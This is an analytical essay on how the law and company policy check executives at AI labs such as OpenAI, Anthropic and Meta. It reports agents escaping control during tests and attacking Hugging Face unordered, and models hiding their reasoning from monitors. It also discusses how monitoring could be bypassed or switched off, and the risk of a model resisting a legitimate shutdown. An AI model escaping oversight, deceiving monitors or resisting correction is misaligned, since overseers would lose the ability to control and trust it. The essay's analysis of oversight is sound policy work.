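Open Casebook notes that if a deal has the necessary approval, shareholders cannot get damages or a court order against the insider over the conflict of interest. Suppose Zuckerberg wanted Meta to rent chips at a discount to a lab he owned. A committee of two disinterested directors could approve the lease, provided they knew the important facts and acted in good faith and without gross negligence. A court would presume they were disinterested if they met the stock exchange's tests of independence from both Meta and Zuckerberg. Their election by Zuckerberg would not by itself count against them.

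Zuckerberg would still have to persuade the committee, which is a real obstacle because the directors who negotiated over Meta's Class C shares in 2026 bargained hard. But their approval probably gives Meta a strong defense against the pension funds suing over the plan.

Altman has no shareholder votes, so a similar rule for directors and officers covers his conflicts. For example, OpenAI has been in talks to buy power from Helion Energy, one of his largest investments, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. If OpenAI's disinterested directors approve a Helion contract after learning the important facts, shareholders will find it very hard to challenge.

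SB 21 also narrowed the definition of a controlling shareholder. A manager without a majority must now hold at least a third of the votes to qualify. Musk, with 22% at Tesla, would not have met that test. The law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock argue that the older rules still apply to people whom courts treated as controllers but whom the new definition excludes. An essay on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2025) calls their claim "jaw-dropping." If they are right, a dominant chief executive with a modest stake might face a stricter test than a founder with 60% of the votes.

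Other changes make abuse harder to punish or discover. Controlling shareholders no longer owe damages for mere carelessness, according to Mayer Brown's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Safe Harbor Procedures for Conflicted Transactions*. A shareholder who asks to inspect company records before suing can usually get only formal documents such as board minutes, so the inspection could miss an order to move chips that appears only in emails.

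A shareholder of the energy company Clearway challenged the company's $117 million purchase of assets from its controlling stockholder. He argued that SB 21 was invalid because it limited the Court of Chancery's powers and wiped out existing claims (case summarized in Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives*). Delaware's supreme court rejected both arguments on February 27, 2026. SB 21 therefore also protects deals made before it passed, unless they were already in litigation by February 17, 2025.

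### Texas's ownership threshold

Texas went further in May 2025 with SB 29, which lets listed companies set a minimum stake, of up to 3% of the shares, that shareholders must own to bring a derivative suit. It also wrote the business judgment rule into statute, so a shareholder who sues the directors or officers of such a company must show fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an act beyond the company's powers.

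At a company worth $1 trillion, 3% is $30 billion. Tesla adopted the full 3% threshold within days, and SpaceX has the same one. Under that rule, Tornetta would have needed about 97 million Tesla shares to sue, instead of nine. Shareholders can combine their holdings, but hardly anyone owns that much of Tesla besides Musk and the largest index fund managers, and those managers very rarely sue the companies they invest in.

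A $30 billion threshold stops strong cases as well as weak ones. Supporters of the law argue that lawyers use shareholders with tiny stakes to bring weak cases and collect fees. This does happen, and the $345 million fee that the Court of Chancery awarded in the Tesla case hurt Delaware's reputation, though the supreme court later cut the fee sharply.

A controlling shareholder can also help choose which state's law applies. When Tripadvisor's controller backed its move from Delaware to Nevada, where insiders are harder to sue, other shareholders argued that he had to prove the move was fair. In February 2025 Delaware's supreme court applied the business judgment rule instead, because the move was not meant to escape any particular lawsuit. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported a few days earlier that Meta was considering leaving Delaware. Zuckerberg has the votes to approve a move, but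 the board would have to agree first.

### The Meta directors' case

Directors must also make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's most important risks. This oversight duty, often called the *Caremark* duty after a 1996 Delaware case, seems well suited to AI companies. If directors had no system for learning that models were escaping from tests, or ignored repeated warnings, shareholders could try to hold them personally liable.

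The Meta case shows how difficult that is. In 2012 Facebook agreed with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to get users' permission before sharing their data. It later emerged that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on millions of users without their consent. Karen Sbriglio filed the first derivative complaint on April 25, 2018, according to PPC Land's *Meta settles shareholder lawsuit for $190 million over privacy failures*.

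The shareholders accused the directors of failing to stop repeated privacy violations. They also argued that the company had overpaid in its $5 billion settlement with the FTC in 2019 because the directors wanted to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that they sought at least $7 billion.

Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026) describes the shareholder case as the first to reach trial on *Caremark* claims. The trial began on July 16, 2025, and the parties settled after one day of testimony, before Zuckerberg had to give evidence. The $190 million settlement was less than 3% of what the shareholders had asked for.

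The money went to Meta rather than to individual investors, as Claims Journal's *Meta Board Resolves Investors’ Privacy Claims for $190 Million* (2025) explains. The $190 million equals about 14 hours of Meta's spending in 2025. The court approved the deal in April 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026) reports that insurers would pay, so the deal probably cost the directors themselves little or nothing.

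A settlement does not prove that the directors did anything wrong, and the shareholders may have accepted so little because their case was weak. Still, the prospect of cross-examination seems to have put some pressure on Meta to settle, though only seven years after the complaint.

### Who can enforce a public benefit purpose

Shareholders of a public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic or OpenAI's business, need a minimum stake to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit with the public interest. According to Justia's *2023 Delaware Code* (2023), they must own, individually or together, at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of shares.

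The 2% and $2 million figures are equal at a company worth $100 million. For any listed company worth more than that, the threshold is $2 million. The table compares the smallest holdings that allow someone to sue at a company worth $1 trillion.

| Type of company and suit | Minimum holding |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Delaware company, derivative suit | One share |
| Listed Delaware PBC, suit over balancing | $2 million |
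| Unlisted Delaware PBC, suit over balancing | $20 billion |
| Listed Texas company with a 3% threshold, derivative suit | $30 billion |

Anthropic's listing therefore made its public purpose much easier to enforce. At the offering price, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, a 2% stake would have cost about $30 billion. A shareholder now needs only about 24,100 shares. OpenAI is still unlisted, and its threshold is about $17 billion at its March 2026 valuation. The OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft each own more than that, but very few others could reach it alone.

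The threshold applies only to claims about balancing. If an insider at Anthropic rented the company's chips to a personal venture at a discount, the ordinary rules would apply and one share would be enough to sue.

A wealthy campaign group could buy $2 million of Anthropic stock to be able to sue, but in a derivative suit it would generally need to have owned shares when the directors made the decision it was challenging. An investor who thought Anthropic was giving up too much profit could also sue.

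Under the Delaware Code, directors of a public benefit corporation satisfy their duty to balance profit with other interests if their decision is informed and disinterested, and some person of sound judgment would approve it. A lawsuit claiming that they breached this duty would therefore probably fail. Suppose Anthropic's directors read a safety team's objections to a new model, discuss them for an hour and vote to release it anyway. A court would be very unlikely to intervene.

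Members of the affected public cannot sue over how directors balance competing interests, because under the code directors owe them no duty on account of their interest in the company's purpose. Someone harmed by an AI model may be able to sue over the injury, but cannot ask a court to make the directors give the mission more weight. A PBC must report to its shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years, but it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

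### What stock exchanges waive

Nasdaq and the NYSE waive most of their rules on independent directors for controlled companies, where one holder or group controls the election of directors. These are the companies where other investors have the most use for independent directors. The exchanges reason that a majority owner is entitled to choose the board. That makes sense for a subsidiary with a few outside investors, but it is harder to justify when a founder's voting majority comes from supervoting shares rather than majority ownership.

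Controlled companies still need an audit committee of independent directors, although a newly listed company has a year to comply fully. At Nasdaq companies, this committee or another independent group must review deals between the company and its insiders. These are probably the most useful rules that still apply to controlled companies, because someone besides the founder is supposed to see such deals. But no exchange rule covers who gets the company's chips or has access to its best model. The ultimate penalty for breaking the rules is removal from the exchange, after warnings and time to fix the problem. Removal would hurt outside shareholders without taking any votes from the founder.

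### California's suit against OpenAI

State attorneys general can sue an AI company without owning shares in it. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's business over the July attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents (Rijo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents*).

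The suit makes two claims, one under California's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. It does not rely on the conditions that OpenAI accepted in 2025 to get its restructuring through, and a detailed summary in *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026) lists no claim for breach of them. The complaint does mention that the Foundation is responsible for overseeing safety at the business. Bonta may have preferred the general laws because he can use them without proving that the Foundation's directors failed in that role. Those laws also apply to companies that have made no agreement with the state, so the case could matter for Meta or SpaceX.

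California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits they produced and pay $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the judge counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI, but if the judge counted a million misled customers, it would be $5 billion. The orders about testing could matter more than either sum.

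OpenAI responded that every major AI lab faces this problem and that the suit singles it out. Its spokesperson also pointed to the technical and independent reports the company has published, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The court has not yet ruled on any of the allegations.

The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. If that is true, even a government with subpoena power struggled to learn what was happening inside the company, and shareholders would find it harder.

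Florida sued OpenAI in June and named Altman personally as a defendant. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* sets out the accusations. Eight more states sued on October 14. According to Vinyas, some of the states' suits ask courts to stop OpenAI from evaluating or developing new models until outsiders have verified its safeguards. The FTC is investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic.

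These cases are about harm to consumers and the public, so they could restrain an insider whose project injures people outside the company. They would do little to restrain an insider who secretly took control of a model but had not yet used it against anyone.

### How quickly courts can act

An insider can act much faster than most lawsuits proceed. A chief executive can reassign chips in an afternoon, and SpaceX's purchase of xAI took effect on the day Musk announced it.

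| Legal action | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Meta directors' privacy case | More than 7 years from complaint to settlement |
| Tesla pay case | 7½ years from complaint to final ruling |
| California's suit against OpenAI | 4 months from the attack to the complaint |
| Twitter's suit to make Musk buy it | 3½ months from complaint to purchase |
| *Hollinger International v. Black* | Under 6 weeks from the disputed deal to the ruling |

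The two fastest cases show that Delaware's courts can stop or compel a powerful insider when the matter is urgent. In July 2022, Twitter sued Musk for trying to back out of buying the company. The court scheduled a trial for October, and he completed the purchase that month.

Conrad Black, who controlled the newspaper publisher Hollinger International through supervoting shares, is a closer parallel to the founders of AI companies. He had promised to let Hollinger's board look for a better deal, but in January 2004 he agreed to sell his holding company to the Barclay brothers. He then used his votes to rewrite the bylaws so that the directors could not interfere. In February the Court of Chancery struck down the new bylaws and blocked the sale.

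But the directors of Twitter and Hollinger knew at once what the insider was doing, and they could use company money to pay lawyers. Tesla's shareholders learned from Nvidia's emails, six months after the fact, that Musk had redirected the company's chips. If a founder began a secret ten-week training run in March and the news leaked in September, the run would have ended before anyone could sue, and even a court that ruled within six weeks could not stop it.

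California acted quickly by the usual standards. Bonta's office opened its investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). But the case could take years. Commenting on Vinyas's summary, Garrett Baker doubted that the case would move fast enough to have any effect unless the state asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order a judge can issue before trial.

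Lawsuits can deter people even when they are slow. A founder whose fortune is in company stock has reason to worry about damages years later, and directors may refuse to approve a deal they would have to defend under oath. The threat of a lawsuit is most effective against someone who wants money, and much less effective against someone who expects AI to put him beyond the reach of courts.

Some harm is also hard to undo. Regulators can order a company to delete a model, as the FTC did in 2021 with the photo app Everalbum, which had trained facial recognition on users' pictures. But deletion does not remove copies that someone has already taken or reverse what the model has already done.

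Public officials have more influence when a company needs their cooperation in advance. The California Department of Justice spent a year and a half investigating and negotiating over OpenAI's restructuring, and won concessions because OpenAI wanted to avoid a court fight over the deal. Officials have less influence over decisions such as moving the company's chips to a new project, which a chief executive can do without asking any attorney general.

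## What a chief executive can order without a vote

The chief executive of an AI company can reassign its computers and staff and choose who uses an unreleased model without asking shareholders, and usually without asking the board. The leading companies' written policies on using dangerous models internally are less detailed than their policies on releasing them.

### Buying chips and moving them

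At a Delaware company, the bylaws or the board set out what each officer may do. Where there is no written rule, courts generally assume that a chief executive can handle ordinary business but needs the board's approval for anything extraordinary. An outsider, such as a cloud provider, can usually hold the company to a contract if it reasonably believed the chief executive had authority to sign, even if the board had privately forbidden the deal.

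The law reserves a few decisions for the board, such as issuing shares, paying dividends and proposing a merger. Boards usually keep others for themselves, including the annual budget, executive pay, and loans or contracts above a set value.

These limits apply mostly to money and shares, and much less to how the company uses what it already owns. Suppose a board lets the chief executive sign contracts worth up to $500 million. She needs a vote to buy $10 billion of chips, but she can later move every chip to a different project without one, because the company isn't buying or selling anything. The directors may have approved the purchase with a particular plan in mind, but the plan doesn't bind her unless they made it a condition.

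Delaware law requires a shareholder vote on a sale, lease or exchange of substantially all of a company's assets, but not on moving chips between two teams or giving three employees private access to the company's best model. An exclusive license to that model might come close to such a sale if the model made up most of the company's value.

OpenAI's response to the July attack on Hugging Face suggests how much management can decide. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On August 18 it was still holding back its largest planned run. It had also expanded its monitoring, which added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. The announcement mentions no board vote, though management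 may well have consulted directors. These orders made the company more cautious, but a chief executive could use the same authority to speed up a run or cut the monitoring budget.

A board could reserve some of these decisions, for example by requiring a vote before anyone moves more than a tenth of the chips, but the right threshold is hard to choose. At a lab with a million chips, a project using 50,000 would need no vote under that rule, although it would be as large as the cluster Tesla was building in Texas in 2024. A much lower threshold would cover the project, but directors would also have to vote on routine changes that engineers make every week.

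### Who approves a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decide whether to go ahead with a new model and accept any remaining risk. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders first reviews the model's tests, judges whether the safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation.

The same person appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can make decisions without the group. Under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster," so this person can approve a release over the advisers' objections. The board can reverse the decision, and the Foundation's safety committee can halt the release.

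OpenAI can also relax its own requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that this has happened, announce the change publicly, conclude that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are reasonable, but under the framework OpenAI's management judges whether the company has met them.

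Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used to require two people to make the final decision together. In the May 2025 version, these were the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy. That version also committed Anthropic to giving staff a way to report violations to the officer anonymously. Requiring the officer's agreement provides some check on the chief executive, but an officer who works for the chief executive may find it hard to refuse.

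Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy with version 3 in February. According to its list of changes, in April the company gave the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust regular briefings and the power to request an outside review of its Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. The power to request a review is different from a right to stop a release, and as Stokel-Walker observed, the prospectus does not make clear who has the final say.

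The other three companies also leave the decision with management. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 allows the general release of a model that reaches a dangerous level of capability only after an internal governance body accepts the written case that it is safe. Earlier versions named councils of Google and DeepMind staff as examples. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 relies on "senior-level decision-makers." xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 planned a "risk owner" for each main danger, such as cyberattacks, but did not name the person who approves a release.

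| Company | Who approves a release | Main provision on internal use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive or delegate | Review of major new agents, even if only staff use them |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer under the 2025 policy | Risk Reports that trustees can have outsiders review |
| Google DeepMind | An internal governance body | Safety review before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research |
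| Meta | Senior managers | Access for only a small research team if a model is high-risk |
| xAI | Not specified | Very little |

None of these policies is a law or a charter provision. The managers who follow them can usually also rewrite them.

### What the frameworks leave out about internal use

Frameworks that do cover internal use mainly treat the model as the danger. OpenAI's framework, for example, requires safeguards against misuse before outsiders get a model that could greatly help with cyberattacks. Before staff use the same model on a large scale, the framework requires safeguards against misalignment, the risk that the model pursues aims nobody gave it. That risk does not include an executive telling an obedient model to do something harmful.

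The framework does require safeguards at its highest level of risk, called Critical, to work against malicious people inside the company as well as outside it. Its general security rules also require logs and limit access to what each job requires, though the chief executive decides what the jobs are.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and Europe, is narrower. It applies to models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases," to models it uses internally. For internal use, it addresses the risk that a model circumvents oversight, and a model that does exactly what an authorized executive asks is not doing that.

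In April 2025 OpenAI committed to halting development of any model that reached the Critical level until it had specified suitable safeguards, and it expected to update the framework before any model got that far. On August 7, 2026, it announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in a model called Astra, which it had concluded the night before. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused only the internal work with Astra that did not yet meet new security controls. Eleven days later OpenAI still described the framework update as future work. In September, its *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and described stronger safeguards for the model's release.

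OpenAI can fairly argue that the new controls were the safeguards its framework called for. But the people who wanted to develop Astra also wrote the controls and judged them sufficient.

The gap will matter more if companies stop releasing their best models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources, who said that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Staff at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and some think training should stop. One reason is that the most advanced models have shown signs of hiding their reasoning or giving monitors a false account of it.

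Keeping such a model inside the company would protect the public from misuse by outsiders, but it would also bypass every check tied to release. The people who decided which staff and projects could use the model would control something that no customer, rival or government could buy. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company is responsible for how it uses models itself.

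### What directors are told

Directors can reverse only decisions they know about, and they learn about most of them from the managers they supervise. The best-known example is the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which OpenAI's directors learned about from social media. OpenAI saw ChatGPT as a modest research preview built on technology already available to developers, so management may not have thought the launch needed a board discussion. That excuse is plausible, but it also shows the weakness of letting management decide what is important enough to tell the board.

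Toner made a more serious complaint on *The TED AI Show* in May 2024. She said Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which made it "basically impossible" to know how well they worked.

*The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, describes a related case. In late 2022, Altman told directors that a safety board run jointly with Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and found that the joint board had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. Even if these were misunderstandings, the outside directors learned of the skipped safety review by luck, when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it.

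Any director of a Delaware company can inspect its records for a purpose related to the job, and can go to court if management refuses. A 2023 ruling involving McDonald's held that officers must report serious warning signs to their superiors or the board. But a director has to suspect something to know which records to ask for. Directors also run little legal risk by trusting management, because Delaware law protects those who rely in good faith on what officers tell them. Checking may damage their working relationship with management.

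Faster research would make the timing worse. Meta's board met about every six and a half weeks on average in 2025. OpenAI's framework counts a model as Critical for self-improvement if it can repeatedly produce a new generation of models five times as fast as in 2024, perhaps in four weeks. At that speed, a company could start and finish a new generation between two board meetings.

Anthropic's trustees have the same difficulty but are a step further removed, because they are not in the boardroom and their briefings come from the company. Their power to ask for outside reviewers is therefore one of the more useful changes of 2026, though the reviewers start from a report Anthropic wrote.

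### What staff can refuse to do

Employees often know things their directors don't. A chief executive who wants to use a model for something illegal has needed engineers to train it, others to give it computers, and a security team willing to ignore it. Any of them can refuse, resign or tell someone outside the company. The 2023 letter from OpenAI's staff showed how much power employees can have when nearly all of them act together.

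A simple model shows why numbers matter. If n people must know about a project, and each has an independent chance p of exposing it, the chance that everyone stays silent is:

(1 − p)^n

The next table assumes that each person has a 2% chance of speaking out. The figure is only an illustration.

| People who must know | Chance that all of them stay silent |
|---|---|
| 200 | 2% |
| 50 | 36% |
| 20 | 67% |
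| 5 | 90% |

If AI did the work of 180 people on a 200-person project, a secret that would almost certainly have come out would probably be kept, even if no one became less honest. The real effect could be greater, because a leader who needs only five people can choose the most loyal five. In a large team, one objection may also encourage others.

This part of the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* applies most directly to a company, and it also weakens the threat to resign.

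Speaking out can already cost employees money. In May 2024 *Vox* reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize it, or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report.

A chief executive or a senior manager can dismiss employees without a vote. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the research organization that OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. He said the company told him, only verbally, that it had fired him for the way he communicated with METR. The third, Jasmine Wang, said the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email, which OpenAI had allowed her to do for recruiting. The three published a letter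 warning that their dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak up (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct and clear violations of its rules for handling information. It did not link the dismissals to METR or to the attack. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company also denied having abandoned a recent safety commitment. OpenAI has not published the specific violations, so outsiders can't tell who is right. An employee deciding whether to report something has the same limited information and might reasonably keep quiet.

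### How much of the work AI already does

AI does much of the coding at these companies. Dario Amodei said in October 2025 that it was already writing 90% of the code at Anthropic. The company still needed its staff, though. In an August 2025 Anthropic survey, 132 of its engineers and researchers reported using Claude in about 60% of their work, but most said they could fully hand over no more than a fifth of it. They were using much weaker models than the ones available now.

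The companies intend to go much further. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic says in its prospectus that AI that improves AI is the core of its business plan, and warns that it could lose to its rivals without such AI. OpenAI wrote in August that it expects models to "soon drive most security work," including defending against other models.

The security team is among the most likely to notice an executive misusing a model. OpenAI's new monitoring begins with automated detectors, which pass suspicious activity to automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts safety, security and research staff, who are supposed to pause the activity unless they can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that by November OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses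 that involved tools. The system looks for unauthorized access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. It may miss an order from the chief executive, which is authorized almost by definition, and anyone who can change the detectors' instructions can change which activity staff are alerted to.

### Reasons to doubt the argument

AI workers may leave better evidence than human ones. A company can record every instruction a model receives and every action it takes, but it has no record of what two engineers said over lunch. A secret project run by five people and a thousand copies of a model could produce millions of pages of logs. Those logs would help expose the project only if someone independent could read them and the five people didn't control them.

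A chief executive may also be unable to control the models. Sources told Mills that the most capable ones had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain in internal tests, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face though nobody had ordered them to. Anyone planning to seize power with such a system would have to worry that it might expose the plan or pursue a different goal. But many abuses need much less than perfect obedience. For example, a model that could find embarrassing information about a regulator would be useful even if it sometimes failed.

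Staff were never a dependable check. Mira Murati gave OpenAI's directors much of their evidence against Altman but did not tell her colleagues that she had. Large groups of people have also kept working on projects that some of them thought were wrong. If refusal was always rare, the argument overstates how much of a check AI removes.

Automation could even give the remaining staff more power for a time. If twenty people can run a lab, each of them is harder to replace than one engineer among thousands. They would lose that power once AI could do their jobs too, and until then the company could afford to pay all twenty extremely well to stay cooperative.

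Nobody has shown that a leading lab could run a large secret project without dozens of people finding out. But the number of people such a project requires is probably falling, and no law or company policy sets a minimum.

### A second signature and an outside reader

One remedy is to require more than one person to approve sensitive actions. OpenAI already uses multi-person approval and detailed logging to protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers a thief would need to copy a model). Companies could apply the same rule to the use of models, so that no one person could start a large private run or turn off its monitoring.

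Who signs matters more than the number of signatures. The US military requires two people to launch a nuclear missile, which prevents one officer from launching alone, but the president can still order a launch without anyone else's consent. Similarly, if both signatories at an AI lab report to the chief executive, the rule protects the company from its engineers but does little to restrain the chief executive. That would require at least one signatory whom the chief executive could not dismiss.

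Outsiders could also read the logs. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release misses dangers that arise earlier, inside the company. Apollo points out that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, and wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees. It hopes to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the July attack supports its point.

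Altman promised that kind of access on September 12, and Anthropic has made a similar pledge. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Many safety researchers think the program falls far short of Altman's promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, though he considers the four organizations good choices and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. Because the invitation was voluntary, nobody could easily force OpenAI to keep them.

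An evaluator who checks only whether models misbehave could miss misconduct by an executive. To detect it, outsiders would need to see who gave a model its instructions, how many chips the work used and whether anybody had exempted the work from monitoring. They would also need permission to tell the board or the authorities without first asking management.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. This would move the check from release to training, where the present frameworks are weakest. The requirement would restrain a chief executive only if someone else had to accept the documents.

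### Models that refuse their own makers

If AI replaces staff who could refuse an order, companies could train the AI to refuse too. Anthropic's constitution, its published account of how Claude should behave, tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. The constitution compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters.

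This safeguard is promising because it would work inside the company, without a director or regulator having to find out first. However, the constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and some of the company's specialized models do not fully fit it. Labs also need versions that rarely refuse, since refusals could hide what a model is able to do. OpenAI's framework calls for testing dangerous capabilities with a version that has "a negligible rate of safety-based refusals." An executive who wanted an obedient model would need only to get access to the one used for testing.

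Someone who controls training could also remove a model's refusals. To prevent this, a lab would have to restrict who can retrain its best models and let outsiders check that the version in use is the one they tested.

Letting a model judge its maker's orders also carries a risk, because the model can be wrong. If it mistook a legitimate shutdown for a coup and refused to comply, that would itself be a serious safety failure. Refusing to take part in an illegal act is much safer than resisting or sabotaging the people who ordered it, and a well-designed model would do no more than refuse.

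### Rules on internal use and whistleblowers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is unusual in covering companies' internal use of their own models. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks from that use. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are exempt from public records requests. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, a small sum for any of the five companies.

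The law's definition of catastrophic risk has the same limitation as the companies' frameworks. It covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, but only if a model helps create weapons of mass destruction, evades human control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. It would not obviously cover a cyberattack that an executive personally supervised or the secret use of a model to win an election.

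SB 53 also protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks. A company may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company must keep it from that person. This gives boards information that does not depend on the chief executive's goodwill, provided the chief executive's subordinates do not run the channel.

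An engineer outside the safety teams might not be covered, though California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports illegal conduct to the government. Neither law clearly protects someone who talks to an outside evaluator, as Korbak's job required.

Europe's rules protect whistleblowers more broadly, though they are weaker on internal use. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower protections have applied to people who report violations of its AI Act, and in some circumstances they also cover public disclosures. But many people who build frontier models work in the United States or Britain, where these protections may not help them.

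Companies can voluntarily follow the EU code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, they should assign responsibility for serious risks at every level, including the body that supervises management. An annual reminder of the whistleblower policy counts as one sign of a healthy attitude to risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but the act still applies to it.

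The act mainly regulates models that companies put on the European market. Its preamble makes an exception for a model used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company that kept its best model for its own research might try to use that exception, and a regulator would find it hard to check the claim from outside.

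## How many people must agree at each firm

At all five firms, the chief executive can probably redirect the firm's computers or keep a model private without anyone else's agreement. The firms differ much more in who could stop the chief executive or dismiss them afterward.

The table lists the smallest controlling group for each of the five test orders, followed by the people who could permanently block the order. The answers hold if every director attends and has one vote, and if anyone who can replace directors can find new ones who will obey. An asterisk marks an answer that depends on unpublished documents or on a point the published ones don't settle.

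| Order | Meta | Alphabet | SpaceX | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss the chief executive | 1: Zuckerberg. Block: Zuckerberg | 2: Page and Brin. Block: the same two | 1: Musk. Block: Musk | 5 of the company's 9 directors. Block: 6 of the Foundation's 11 | 4 of 7 directors. Block: 4 directors, or the founders with enough employees* |
| Merge or sell the firm | 1: Zuckerberg. Block: Zuckerberg | 2: Page and Brin. Block: the same two | 1: Musk. Block: Musk | 6 people on both boards, plus other shareholders*. Block: 6 Foundation directors | 6 founders and directors. Block: 4 founders, or the trust's 4 directors |
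| Move most of the computers | 1: Zuckerberg*. Block: nobody else for long | 1: Pichai*. Block: 6 of 10 directors, or Page and Brin | 1: Musk*. Block: nobody else | 1: Altman*. Block: 5 directors | 1: Amodei*. Block: 4 directors |
| Keep a model for private use | 1: Zuckerberg*. Block: nobody else for long | 1: Pichai*. Block: 6 directors, or Page and Brin | 1: Musk*. Block: nobody else | 1: Altman*. Block: 5 directors | 1: Amodei*. Block: 4 directors |
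| Override a safety objection | 1: Zuckerberg*. Block: nobody else for long | 1: Pichai*. Block: 6 directors, or Page and Brin | 1: Musk*. Block: nobody else | 1: Altman. Block: 3 members of the safety committee*, or 5 directors | 1 or 2: Amodei, perhaps with the officer in charge of the safety policy*. Block: 4 directors |

Most of the asterisks are there because boards rarely publish the limits they set on a chief executive. An unpublished rule requiring a vote before moving large numbers of computers would raise the number of people who must agree from 1 to 4 at Anthropic, or from 1 to 5 at OpenAI.

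Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, according to KSL. The trust elected both. It is not clear whether the committee can stop a release, but if it can, two people could do so.

A low number in the last three rows is a warning, because one person can use the firm's power without asking anybody. But it is good if a few people can dismiss a chief executive who abuses the job, as long as the chief executive isn't one of the people who have to agree.

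### Working out three of the answers

SpaceX has the simplest rule for dismissal, since only a majority of the Class B shares can remove Musk. He holds 5.2 billion of the approximately 5.68 billion Class B shares, and removal takes just over 2.84 billion. The other holders have 477 million in total, so they could not remove him even with the support of every director and every public shareholder. Musk's agreement is therefore both necessary and sufficient. Reuters, in a report carried by the Deccan Chronicle, described his removal as effectively a vote by Musk on himself.

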